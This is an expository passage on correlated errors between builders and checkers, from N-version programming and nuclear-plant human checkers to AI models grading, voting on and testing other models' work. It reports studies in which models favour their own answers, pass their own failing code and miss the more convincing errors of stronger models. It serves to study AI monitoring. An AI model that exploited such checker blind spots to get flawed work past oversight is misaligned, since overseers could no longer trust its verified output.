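The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. As quoted in the reply, they objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, that the students had followed no strict development method, and that 200 tests were too few. They believed a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

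Knight and Leveson answered that their 200 tests were only an entry requirement, since the students had already tested their own programs. They also pointed out that their critics had counted identical faults but not tested whether the programs failed independently. The critics' specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

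The best evidence came from a separate NASA-led project in which Kelly took part. Four universities produced 20 programs with a development method close to the one the critics recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, Eckhardt's group also rejected independence in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment with AI agents as the programmers and also rejected independence (the next section gives their results).

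The critics could still be right that a better process reduces the number of shared failures. Nobody had compared two development methods on the same task, and Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. Their 27 programs were all short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. They also acknowledged that both they and their critics had used students instead of professional programmers. But even an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that shared failures with one written by a Virginia student who had none.

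Extra programs still reduced failures in the experiment. A single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000 cases, while a majority vote of three failed 0.4 times. That failure rate is 17 times lower, but still far higher than it would be if the programs failed independently.

Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that an experiment can't settle the question for very reliable programs. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs. If they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million runs. By the rule given earlier for tests without failures, an engineer would need about 300 million runs without a joint failure to show that they fail together no more often than that.

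### False agreement and error correlation

When two people or models judge the same claims, it is often easier to measure how strongly their errors are correlated than to sort the claims by difficulty. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as both of them accepting the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

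P(false agreement) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

This is the covariance formula again. An error that either happens or doesn't, with probability *p*, has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the covariance of two such errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. But the new formula holds even if the checkers influence each other, because the correlation includes every reason their errors coincide, whether the claims are hard or one checker copies the other.

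Suppose two people at the stadium check the same 1,000 wrong face matches, and one accepts 10% of them and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, the matches that both accept make up 0.5% of the total, or five matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, that share rises to 2.1%, or 21 matches. It can't exceed 5%, or 50 matches, because the better checker accepts only 50. At that limit, the weaker checker makes all of the better one's mistakes and adds no protection.

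The correlation at this limit is only 0.69. It can't reach 1, because two people with different error rates can't make exactly the same errors. A club that measured 0.69 would be wrong to conclude that its checkers were still partly independent.

A modest correlation also matters more when errors are rare. If each person accepts only 1% of wrong matches, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors makes them about 26 times as likely to both accept a wrong match as they would be if their errors were independent, compared with about four times in the previous example.

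Gorbett and colleagues warn that a checker with less correlated errors may also make more of them. In the first example, the club could replace the 5% checker with someone whose errors were completely independent of the other person's. It would gain from this only if the new checker accepted fewer than about 21% of wrong matches. (The next section covers measured correlations between AI models.)

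### Dependence levels for human checkers

Nuclear engineers often have too few records of joint errors to calculate a correlation. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), set out in Swain and Guttmann's handbook. An analyst considers how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time, then chooses one of five levels of dependence. Each level has an equation for the chance that the second person fails, given that the first has failed.

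Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five equations into one. If *k* is the checker's miss rate when working independently and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, the checker misses

*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

of the first person's errors. In other words, the checker is bound to repeat the failure in a fraction *a* of cases, and performs normally in the rest.

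| Dependence | *a* | Misses if *k* is 10% | Misses if *k* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 6% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 15% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns show that a more skilful checker helps less as dependence increases. Replacing a checker who misses 10% of errors with one who misses 1% reduces escapes by 90% at zero dependence, but by less than 10% at high dependence. A plant with high dependence would do better to separate the two people's work.

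These levels are less precise than they look. Yang and Park report that the handbook documents no technical basis for the values of *a*. The handbook recommended that later researchers revise the values when they had data, but analysts have used the same ones for more than four decades.

Yang and Park estimated *a* from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. They used students because professionals made too few errors on the simplified simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, but each was based on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. One of the two estimates of 100% came from a single student who failed at one step and then at the next. The estimate of 20% came from five students who failed at the first step, one of whom also failed at the second. With so few students, the true chance of a second failure could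 be anywhere from under 1% to 72%.

They also had to borrow the value of *k* from another method, because they assumed that earlier actions had already influenced every action in their data. They studied successive steps in one procedure, not a second person checking the first person's work. Their results show how someone could measure dependence, but the results are too uncertain to replace the old values.

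The fingerprint study in the previous section allows a rough comparison with actual second opinions. Its rates of wrong exclusion were 5.3% for one examiner and 0.85% for two on the same pair. These rates imply that a second examiner would repeat about 16% of the first one's wrong exclusions, which corresponds to an *a* of about 11%, between low and moderate. Those examiners worked blind, and a colleague who can already see "match" on the screen is probably more dependent than they were.

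The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a newer model that doesn't rely on five fixed levels. An analyst works out how one failure changes the situation for the next person, for example by leaving less time, and then recalculates that person's chance of failure. This makes the reasoning easier to examine, although the analyst still has to judge how large the effect is.

### Estimating the ratio from planted faults

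An organisation can measure the coincident-failure ratio for its own checkers instead of guessing it. Ghanem shows that the ratio equals the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted independently of the builder.

To estimate the first rate, the hospital could take 400 random letters that the nurse has already checked and ask the doctors who wrote them to confirm the doses. Suppose the doctors find 40 software errors, of which the nurse missed 17, or 42.5%. To estimate the second rate, a pharmacist could replace the software's entry with a wrong dose for another 100 random letters, then correct the records before anyone treats a patient. If the nurse misses 20 of these wrong doses, or 20%, the ratio is 42.5 / 20, or about 2.1, as in the original example.

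The pharmacist has to plant the errors in letters chosen at random. If all the planted errors were in typed letters, the nurse would miss only 15% of them and the ratio would be too high, at 2.8. If the pharmacist reused the software's past errors, the nurse would miss about 42.5% of those as well. The ratio would be 1, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the nurse and the software failed independently.

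The hospital also needs a way to find the real errors without relying on the nurse. An error log that lists only what the nurse caught would show a miss rate of zero. A second nurse who reread the letters might misread the same handwriting, so it is better to ask the doctors.

Small samples leave the ratio very uncertain, as these approximate 95% intervals show:

| Letters reviewed | Real errors missed | Planted errors missed | Ratio | 95% interval |
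|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 2.0 | 0.6–6.4 |
| 400 | 17 of 40 | 20 of 100 | 2.1 | 1.2–3.6 |
| 4,000 | 170 of 400 | 200 of 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.5 |

With the smallest sample, the hospital can't tell whether the nurse's errors are independent of the software's or coincide with them six times as often as they would by chance. With the middle sample, it can tell that the errors aren't independent, but not how strongly they are related. The hospital can easily plant more errors, but doctors have to find the software's own errors by reviewing letters. If the software made an error in only one letter in 1,000, they would have to review about 40,000 letters to find 40.

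Even if the nurse caught all 10 real errors in a small sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Until the hospital has more data, it can calculate a range for the escape rate. With error rates of 10% for the software and 20% for the nurse, the escape rate is 2% if their errors are independent. Even if they aren't, it can't exceed 10%, because that is how often the software makes errors. If the hospital couldn't tolerate an escape rate of 10%, it should not rely on the 2% estimate, which assumes independence.

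## Using AI models as checkers

The hospital could use a second AI model instead of a nurse to check the doses. At one minute per letter, a nurse would need 333 hours to check all 20,000 letters, while a model could probably finish overnight. Models are now commonly used to check other models' work because they save this much time. Gorbett and colleagues list some of the jobs: grading test answers, filtering training data, scoring the outputs that a model learns from, and monitoring how a model behaves in use.

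People could not do much of this work at the scale developers want. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 13,760 judgements of medical answers from eight models. A doctor spending ten minutes on each would need about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

### What a model receives and returns

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three forms of check:

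| Form | What the checker receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A task and two answers | The better answer, or a tie |
| Direct assessment | A task and one answer | A number on a fixed scale |
| Rubric | A task, one answer and one or more criteria | Yes or no for each criterion |

The checker usually doesn't receive the correct answer, because nobody has it yet. The model has to act as the oracle, so its verdict can be no better than its own knowledge. In Ansari and colleagues' main experiment, for example, each model received a question from a US doctor and eight unnamed answers in random order. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, then ranked all eight. The instructions limited it to the question and the answers.

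The random order matters because a model's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that swapping the order of two summaries changed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

### Models that prefer their own answers

Panickssery and colleagues mainly studied self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all preferred their own news summaries to those written by people, and GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it increased as their recognition improved. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, although the researchers accepted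 that a correlation could not prove it.

Newer models also favor their own answers. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each of eight models gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the gap by about 0.09 places, so hiding the names does not remove the bias. In simulated conversations with patients, the gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

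Every model ranked the same answers, so the gap can't come from some models writing better ones. Two explanations are still possible. A model may favour its own style, or it may make the same factual error when it checks an answer as when it wrote it. If a model wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will rate an answer recommending the drug as correct, whoever wrote the answer. Asking the model to be impartial would not correct that error.

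Pombal and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better. They used criteria that an ordinary program can check, so the correct verdict did not depend on taste. For simple instructions such as "no commas", most models showed little or no significant self-preference. For programming problems, the models had to predict whether code would pass particular tests, and most were more lenient towards their own code. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were right overall. A model can easily misunderstand a programming problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it checks it, but is much less likely to misunderstand an instruction about commas.

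*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used a different measure of self-preference on 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own output. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will favour its own output, and should test the model it plans to use for this bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

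### Different models, similar mistakes

Using a different model as the checker avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

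A checker will overrate a model that shares its mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Across nine checkers, models that made mistakes similar to the checker's received higher scores, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

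It therefore seems sensible to choose a checker from another model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether the same claims were true. For their main comparison, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to produce each verdict instead of using the model's written answer.

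The error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim, was nearly as common across families (8.9% of false claims) as within them (9.8%). With a second type of probe, it was slightly more common across families.

The formula in the previous section explains why. For the three families with more than one model, its two terms add up as follows:

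| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Lower correlation could reduce only the second row, and did so by about one percentage point. The rate of false agreement varied far more across pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. An organisation would gain much more by measuring the joint errors of several pairs than by buying from two suppliers.

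After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found false agreement of 13.3% with written verdicts and 9.1% with probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The probes made fewer errors, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts. All these figures come from models judging a fixed list of claims. The correlation may be higher when one model checks text that another has written.

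### A lower bound without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires someone to find out which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without knowing. They pair each claim with its complement, chosen so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask both models about each claim separately. One such pair is:

- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

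A model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them, which is clear without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The researchers call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor. It is a lower bound on how often the two models agree on a false claim.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, but the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Each model's answers are consistent, so a shared flip can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without the correct answer.

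The hospital could apply this to its letters by asking two models whether a letter prescribes 5 mg and, separately, whether it prescribes some other dose. If both models answer yes to both questions, the hospital has found a shared error. But if both misread a handwritten 8 as a 5, they will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and the test will miss the error. The hospital also has to choose the complement carefully. Asking about "5 mg" and "10 mg" would not work, because a letter might prescribe 5 mg in the morning and 10 mg at night, and a model that answered yes to both would be right.

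In the experiments, the floor captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement in written verdicts, depending on the dataset, after the adjustment for answering "yes". With probes, it captured as little as 5%. The floor detects less when models answer more consistently, so developers could bring the floor close to zero by training models to avoid contradictions, without making them more accurate. A high floor is therefore a good reason to reject a pair of models, but they shouldn't be trusted just because the floor is low. The only upper bound available without labels is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, since all of those claims could be false.

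### Forty-eight programs and one circle

A model can also check another's work by doing the same job and comparing the results. Ron and colleagues tested this by repeating the 1986 missile-interceptor experiment with coding agents. They combined 23 models, running in five coding tools, with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Most of the others failed to deliver a program or delivered one that crashed.

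The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random cases. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. In 429 cases, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Nearly all the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the specification's conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a straight line. A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

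Using different tools or languages did not prevent the mistake. Of the pairs of programs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same cases. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases.

Majority voting still reduced failures. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. Groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, far fewer than the worst program's 10,469.

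The average overstates how much voting usually helped, because that one bad program accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, single programs would average 173 failures and groups of three about 123. Voting almost eliminated the failures found in only one program, but it could not correct the circle mistake when two programs in a group contained it.

The experiment used only one specification, which has been public for decades. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. After the researchers had removed programs that failed three basic tests, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of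 what independent failures would have given.

The choice of models mattered most. Three programs from the same model achieved only 27% of the possible gain, whereas mixing models achieved 44%. Asking for an unconventional solution or for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. This is consistent with the small effect of model family that Gorbett and colleagues found, because switching from repeated attempts by one model to different models, the comparison Nogueira and colleagues made, is a much bigger change than switching from one family to another.

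Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. Programs that failed on different tests could also share a cause. For one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignoring where the values were. Counting only the patterns would have made the programs seem much more diverse than they were.

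Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim and colleagues had found that more accurate models made more similar errors. The first study counted failures on the same tests and the second counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so both findings could be right. Neither study included the best models of late 2026.

### Nine checkers, about two votes

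Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For *k* checkers with an average correlation of ρ, it is

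*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

For nine checkers this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar models could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the number of votes to 1.9.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items in the first task, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. All nine models agreed on 319 of the items in the first task, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of them.

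Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel of nine models was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the panel. However, the answer key came from the same crowd.

An average correlation between checkers also may not show how often the whole panel misses the same error. Suppose that three checkers each miss half of all errors, and that any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent checkers would. With these figures, the three might never all miss the same error, or they might all miss the same quarter of errors.

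Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models all failed on the same problem. They were all wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. No vote could have given the right answer to those 17 problems, because no model had proposed it. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and some of the 17 may reflect mistakes in the answer key or the grading.

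Even when one model is right, someone still has to work out which one. In a test of 15 models on mixed questions, the best model scored 92.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic methods of picking the right model for each question. One achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which could have been luck, and the other three did the same as or worse than always using the best model.

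### Training on what the checker accepts

Developers also use a checker's verdicts to train the model it checks. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, and that the checker accepts all the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the 820 answers it accepts, 120, or about 15%, are wrong. If the developer trains the model on the accepted answers, the model may become more likely to make the mistakes that this checker misses, and the checker's verdicts will not reveal the problem.

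Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, develop this idea into a conjecture about a cheap model whose rejected answers go to a stronger "teacher" model for correction. If the cheap model learns only from the corrections, it should stop making the errors that the checker detects but keep making most of those the checker misses. In the example, the rate of undetected errors would start at 12% (30% × 40%) and stay there or fall somewhat. Training on the accepted answers as well should result in a higher rate than training on corrections alone.

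The evidence on training with accepted answers comes from a simulation with a simple classifier, not a language model. Without training, 33% of the answers that reached users were wrong. Training on corrections alone reduced this to 25%, but training on both corrections and accepted answers reduced it only to 30%. Mistakes among the accepted answers therefore cancelled more than half of the improvement.

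Rajput and colleagues also trained real language models, but only on the teacher's corrections. The models got worse, so these runs could not test the conjecture. They did show that a checker's own figures can be misleading. When GPT-4o-mini checked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to school mathematics problems, its estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. This was a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

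A better model can also be harder to check. The same checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the checker cut the share of missed errors from 42% to about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so the developer would have paid for the expensive teacher on nearly half of the questions.

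A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels doesn't simply copy every mistake in them, and it can end up better than the weaker model. Goel and colleagues studied this setting and found that the strong model gained more when the two models made different mistakes. This supports one part of the conjecture, that shared errors are to blame, but it doesn't show how much harm those errors do when a developer repeats the process many times.

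### When a vote is enough

Whether voting corrects a shared mistake depends on how many of the models make it. Because 18 of Ron and colleagues' 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases, 31% of the groups of three got those cases wrong. For groups of five, it would be 27%, and a vote of all 48 would get every case right because the other 30 programs would outvote the 18. As the previous section showed, adding programs makes a wrong vote more likely when most of them share the mistake.

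Voting is most useful when someone has several models and can't tell which is best. It protects them from choosing the worst one, and if occasional errors do little harm, a lower average error rate may be all they need. Someone with enough labelled cases to find the best model should compare it with the vote before paying for the others. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination more reliable than the best single model, which passed every test 98% of the time.

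Shared errors matter more when the specification allows very few failures. A group of three that fails on those 419 cases in a million might be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for launching a missile. It would be safer to stop whenever the three programs disagree, though someone would then have to settle every disagreement. Under this rule, the circle mistake would get through only if all three programs had made it, as happens in about 5% of the groups.

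Shared errors also matter when people skip the items on which the models agree. In Kohli's first task, the majority answer of the nine-model panel was right on 91% of the unanimous items but only 63% of the others, so it makes sense for people to review the disagreements first. But if they reviewed only those, they would have to read 681 of the 1,000 items and would miss the 29 that all nine models got wrong.

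## Designing checks that catch what the builder missed

A check can find errors that a whole panel of models would miss only if it differs from the builder in whatever caused those errors. A checker bought from another company differs in only some of the possible causes.

### What builder and checker may share

Ghanem divides what two AI roles can share into six dimensions. The examples below apply them to the hospital software that copies drug doses from doctors' letters and a second model that checks its output.

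| What they may share | Example | Does a change of vendor alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned from the same public medical texts | Usually not |
| Model lineage | Both models descend from the same base model | Partly |
| Training procedure and vendor | One company trained both models on the same feedback | Yes |
| Tools and context | Both models read text from the same scanning program | No |
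| Method of checking | Both judge by learned patterns, not by fixed rules | No |
| What the check is made against | Both compare the dose with the letter | No |

If the scanning program drops a decimal point and turns 0.5 mg into 5 mg, both models receive the wrong dose, and a checker from any vendor will approve the entry. Giving the checker a photograph of the letter would help more than changing vendors. If the doctor wrote the wrong dose, the checker needs another source, such as the patient's last prescription.

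Ghanem points out that two organisations can also meet all of IEEE 1012's conditions for independence while licensing the same model. To show that models from different vendors share mistakes, Ghanem cites a study by Tihanyi and colleagues, in which nine models wrote about 331,000 programs in C. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Some of these shared errors may come from C itself, which makes certain mistakes easy for anyone to make. Ghanem expects measured overlap in training data, lineage and training procedure to predict shared failures better than the vendor's name does, but has not tested this. For now, the hospital can use the six dimensions as a list of things to vary, but it still has to measure the result.

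### Doing better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone writes programs by the same method, so the same cases are hard for every program. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allows for two programs written by different methods, each with its own hard cases. The covariance between their failure rates across cases can then be negative, in which case fewer errors get through than if the programs failed independently.

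In the earlier example, the dose software made 2,000 errors in 20,000 letters, and a nurse who spent a minute on each letter missed 850 of them. Suppose a pharmacist has the same 333 hours but telephones the doctor's office about each of the 2,000 handwritten letters, at five minutes a call. That leaves about 33 seconds for each typed letter.

| Letters | Software errors | Nurse misses | Pharmacist misses |
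|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 900 | 135 (15%) | 198 (22%) |
| Handwritten | 1,100 | 715 (65%) | 22 (2%) |
| All | 2,000 | 850 | 220 |

Averaged equally over all letters, each person's miss rate is 20%, so if their misses were independent of the software's errors, each would let through 400 wrong doses. The pharmacist lets through only 220, a coincident-failure ratio of 0.55, by checking most thoroughly where the software is weakest.

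A low ratio isn't enough, though. A clerk who missed 5% of the errors in handwritten letters but 95% of those in typed letters would have a ratio of 0.53 and let through 910 wrong doses, more than the nurse. *Modelling software design diversity* warns that a very different but much less reliable program can likewise be a worse partner than a second program made by the better method. It also explains that engineers have no grounds for assuming a negative covariance in a real system, so they have to measure it.

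Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) described an experiment on railway signalling in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They analysed the work of 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested the running program. Each of the two programs had eight seeded faults of kinds that real signalling contractors had found. From the individual results, they calculated how many faults two people would both miss.

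In one program, two readers would miss 25% of the faults and two testers 33%, but a reader and a tester together would miss only 18%. If the reader and the tester missed faults independently of each other, that pair would miss 22%. In the other program, the mixed pair would miss 20%, slightly more than the 19% expected under independence, but still less than two readers (24%) or two testers (28%).

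Readers and testers tended to miss different faults. Readers missed 70% of the faults in code that labels parts of a train's route, while testers missed 29%. On all the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. A manager who already has a reader should therefore add a tester, even though the testers missed more faults overall. The study used only 16 faults and student checkers, so the exact percentages would probably not carry over to a signalling company.

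### Tests written from the specification

AI models that write software can repeat the sepsis company's mistake of putting the same misunderstanding into the product and its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on writing programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform. The models could test their programs before submitting them. AI judges then sorted 249 submissions that had failed the researchers' own tests. They found that in 71 of these, the program and the model's checks shared an error or an unproven assumption. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected answers. A simpler and more common problem, found in 182 submissions, was that the model had not tested enough different situations. Some submissions had both problems.

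In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested a process designed to prevent both problems. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a specification and a few example tests, then wrote a program and its own tests. The checker was the same model in a fresh context, so it had no access to the builder's conversation or tests.

The checker first wrote tests from only the specification and the program's name, and the researchers froze these tests before showing it any code. It then read the program and added more tests. The researchers also gave it up to six altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to catch, so that it could write tests for those too. When a test failed, the builder received the input, the result and the violated requirement, but not the test itself. This made it harder for the builder to write code that merely passed the test. The checker was not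 allowed to repair the program, because that would have made it a second builder.

The researchers ran this process five times on each of three small services. They wrote one themselves, and models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the other two. They measured the tests against 46 seeded faults, each a small change to a correct program that the example tests did not catch.

| Service | Seeded faults | Found by builder's own tests | Found by same model, fresh context | Found by another provider's model |
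|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | 14 | 77% | 93% | 73% |
| Room booking | 17 | 85% | 100% | 92% |
| Equipment loans | 15 | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | | 85% | 95% | 85% |

The checker in a fresh context found 11 of the faults more often than the builder's tests did, and one less often. There was no difference on the other 34.

Two of the seeded faults show what the builder's tests left out. The payment service gives each request a label, so that a customer who sends the same request twice pays only once. The label must be tied to the customer, but one fault tied it to the login session, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The other fault was the same mistake with a bookmark in a list of results. The builder had written both features correctly but never tested what the label and bookmark were tied to, so its tests missed both faults in all five runs.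 The checker caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the study measured how well each set of tests would catch somebody's later mistake, not whether the checker would catch the builder's own. It can't show whether two copies of one model misread a specification in the same way, because the builder didn't misread it.

It also gives little reason to hide the code from the checker. A checker that could see the program from the start found 94% of the faults, compared with 91% for one that never saw it, but the program it saw was correct. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing checkers a faulty program. Four coding agents wrote checks for single requirements, given the specification and an existing program, with instructions to treat the specification as the standard. When the existing program was correct,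 the agents wrote checks that accepted every valid program and rejected the faulty one in 52% to 68% of 100 tasks. When they were shown the faulty program instead, this fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 detected the fault in 33 tasks instead of 66, and its checks rejected the correct program in 31 tasks instead of 4.

A checker can't know beforehand whether the code is correct, so writing and freezing some tests before looking at it is a sensible precaution. In Sion and April's study, combining these tests with tests written after looking at the code found more faults than using either set alone.

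### Whether to use another provider's model

In Sion and April's study, the other provider's model, GPT-5.5, found no more faults on average than the builder's own tests. It found 13 of the 46 faults less often than the fresh copy of the builder's model did. The study compared only one pair of models, so it can't show whether the provider mattered or GPT-5.5 was just worse at this task. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens per run, about 70,000 compared with 126,000 for the fresh copy.

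The finite element study had better results with models from two providers. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them using the task description and a compiled copy whose source code it couldn't read. Of 85 submissions, 79 were correct. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct. In single attempts without testing, Astra got 70 right and Fable 74. But the pairs could also run and revise their programs, and the study included no pair with two copies of the same model, so the gain may have come mostly from the separate tester and the extra attempts.

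A fresh context is therefore the cheaper change and has better evidence behind it. A buyer who also wants another provider should choose the model by how well it finds errors, because skill at writing programs is a poor guide to this. Of the 15 models in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Fable wrote the largest number of correct programs in single attempts, but only half of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected all the faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna got 54% of its programs right, yet 74% of its tests did both.

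### When the check itself is wrong

After their experiment, Sion and April discovered that the program running the tests had started every test without supplying inputs. Any test that needed inputs therefore failed on every program, including the correct one. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. In one run, the builder had identified the cause and refused to change its code.

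Releasing only programs that passed every test would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs with the same-model checker. Repairing the defect reduces this to 8 runs. Fewer than 1% of that checker's tests were truly wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. Most of the wrong tests required behavior that the specification leaves open, such as accepting passwords with characters that a computer can't encode.

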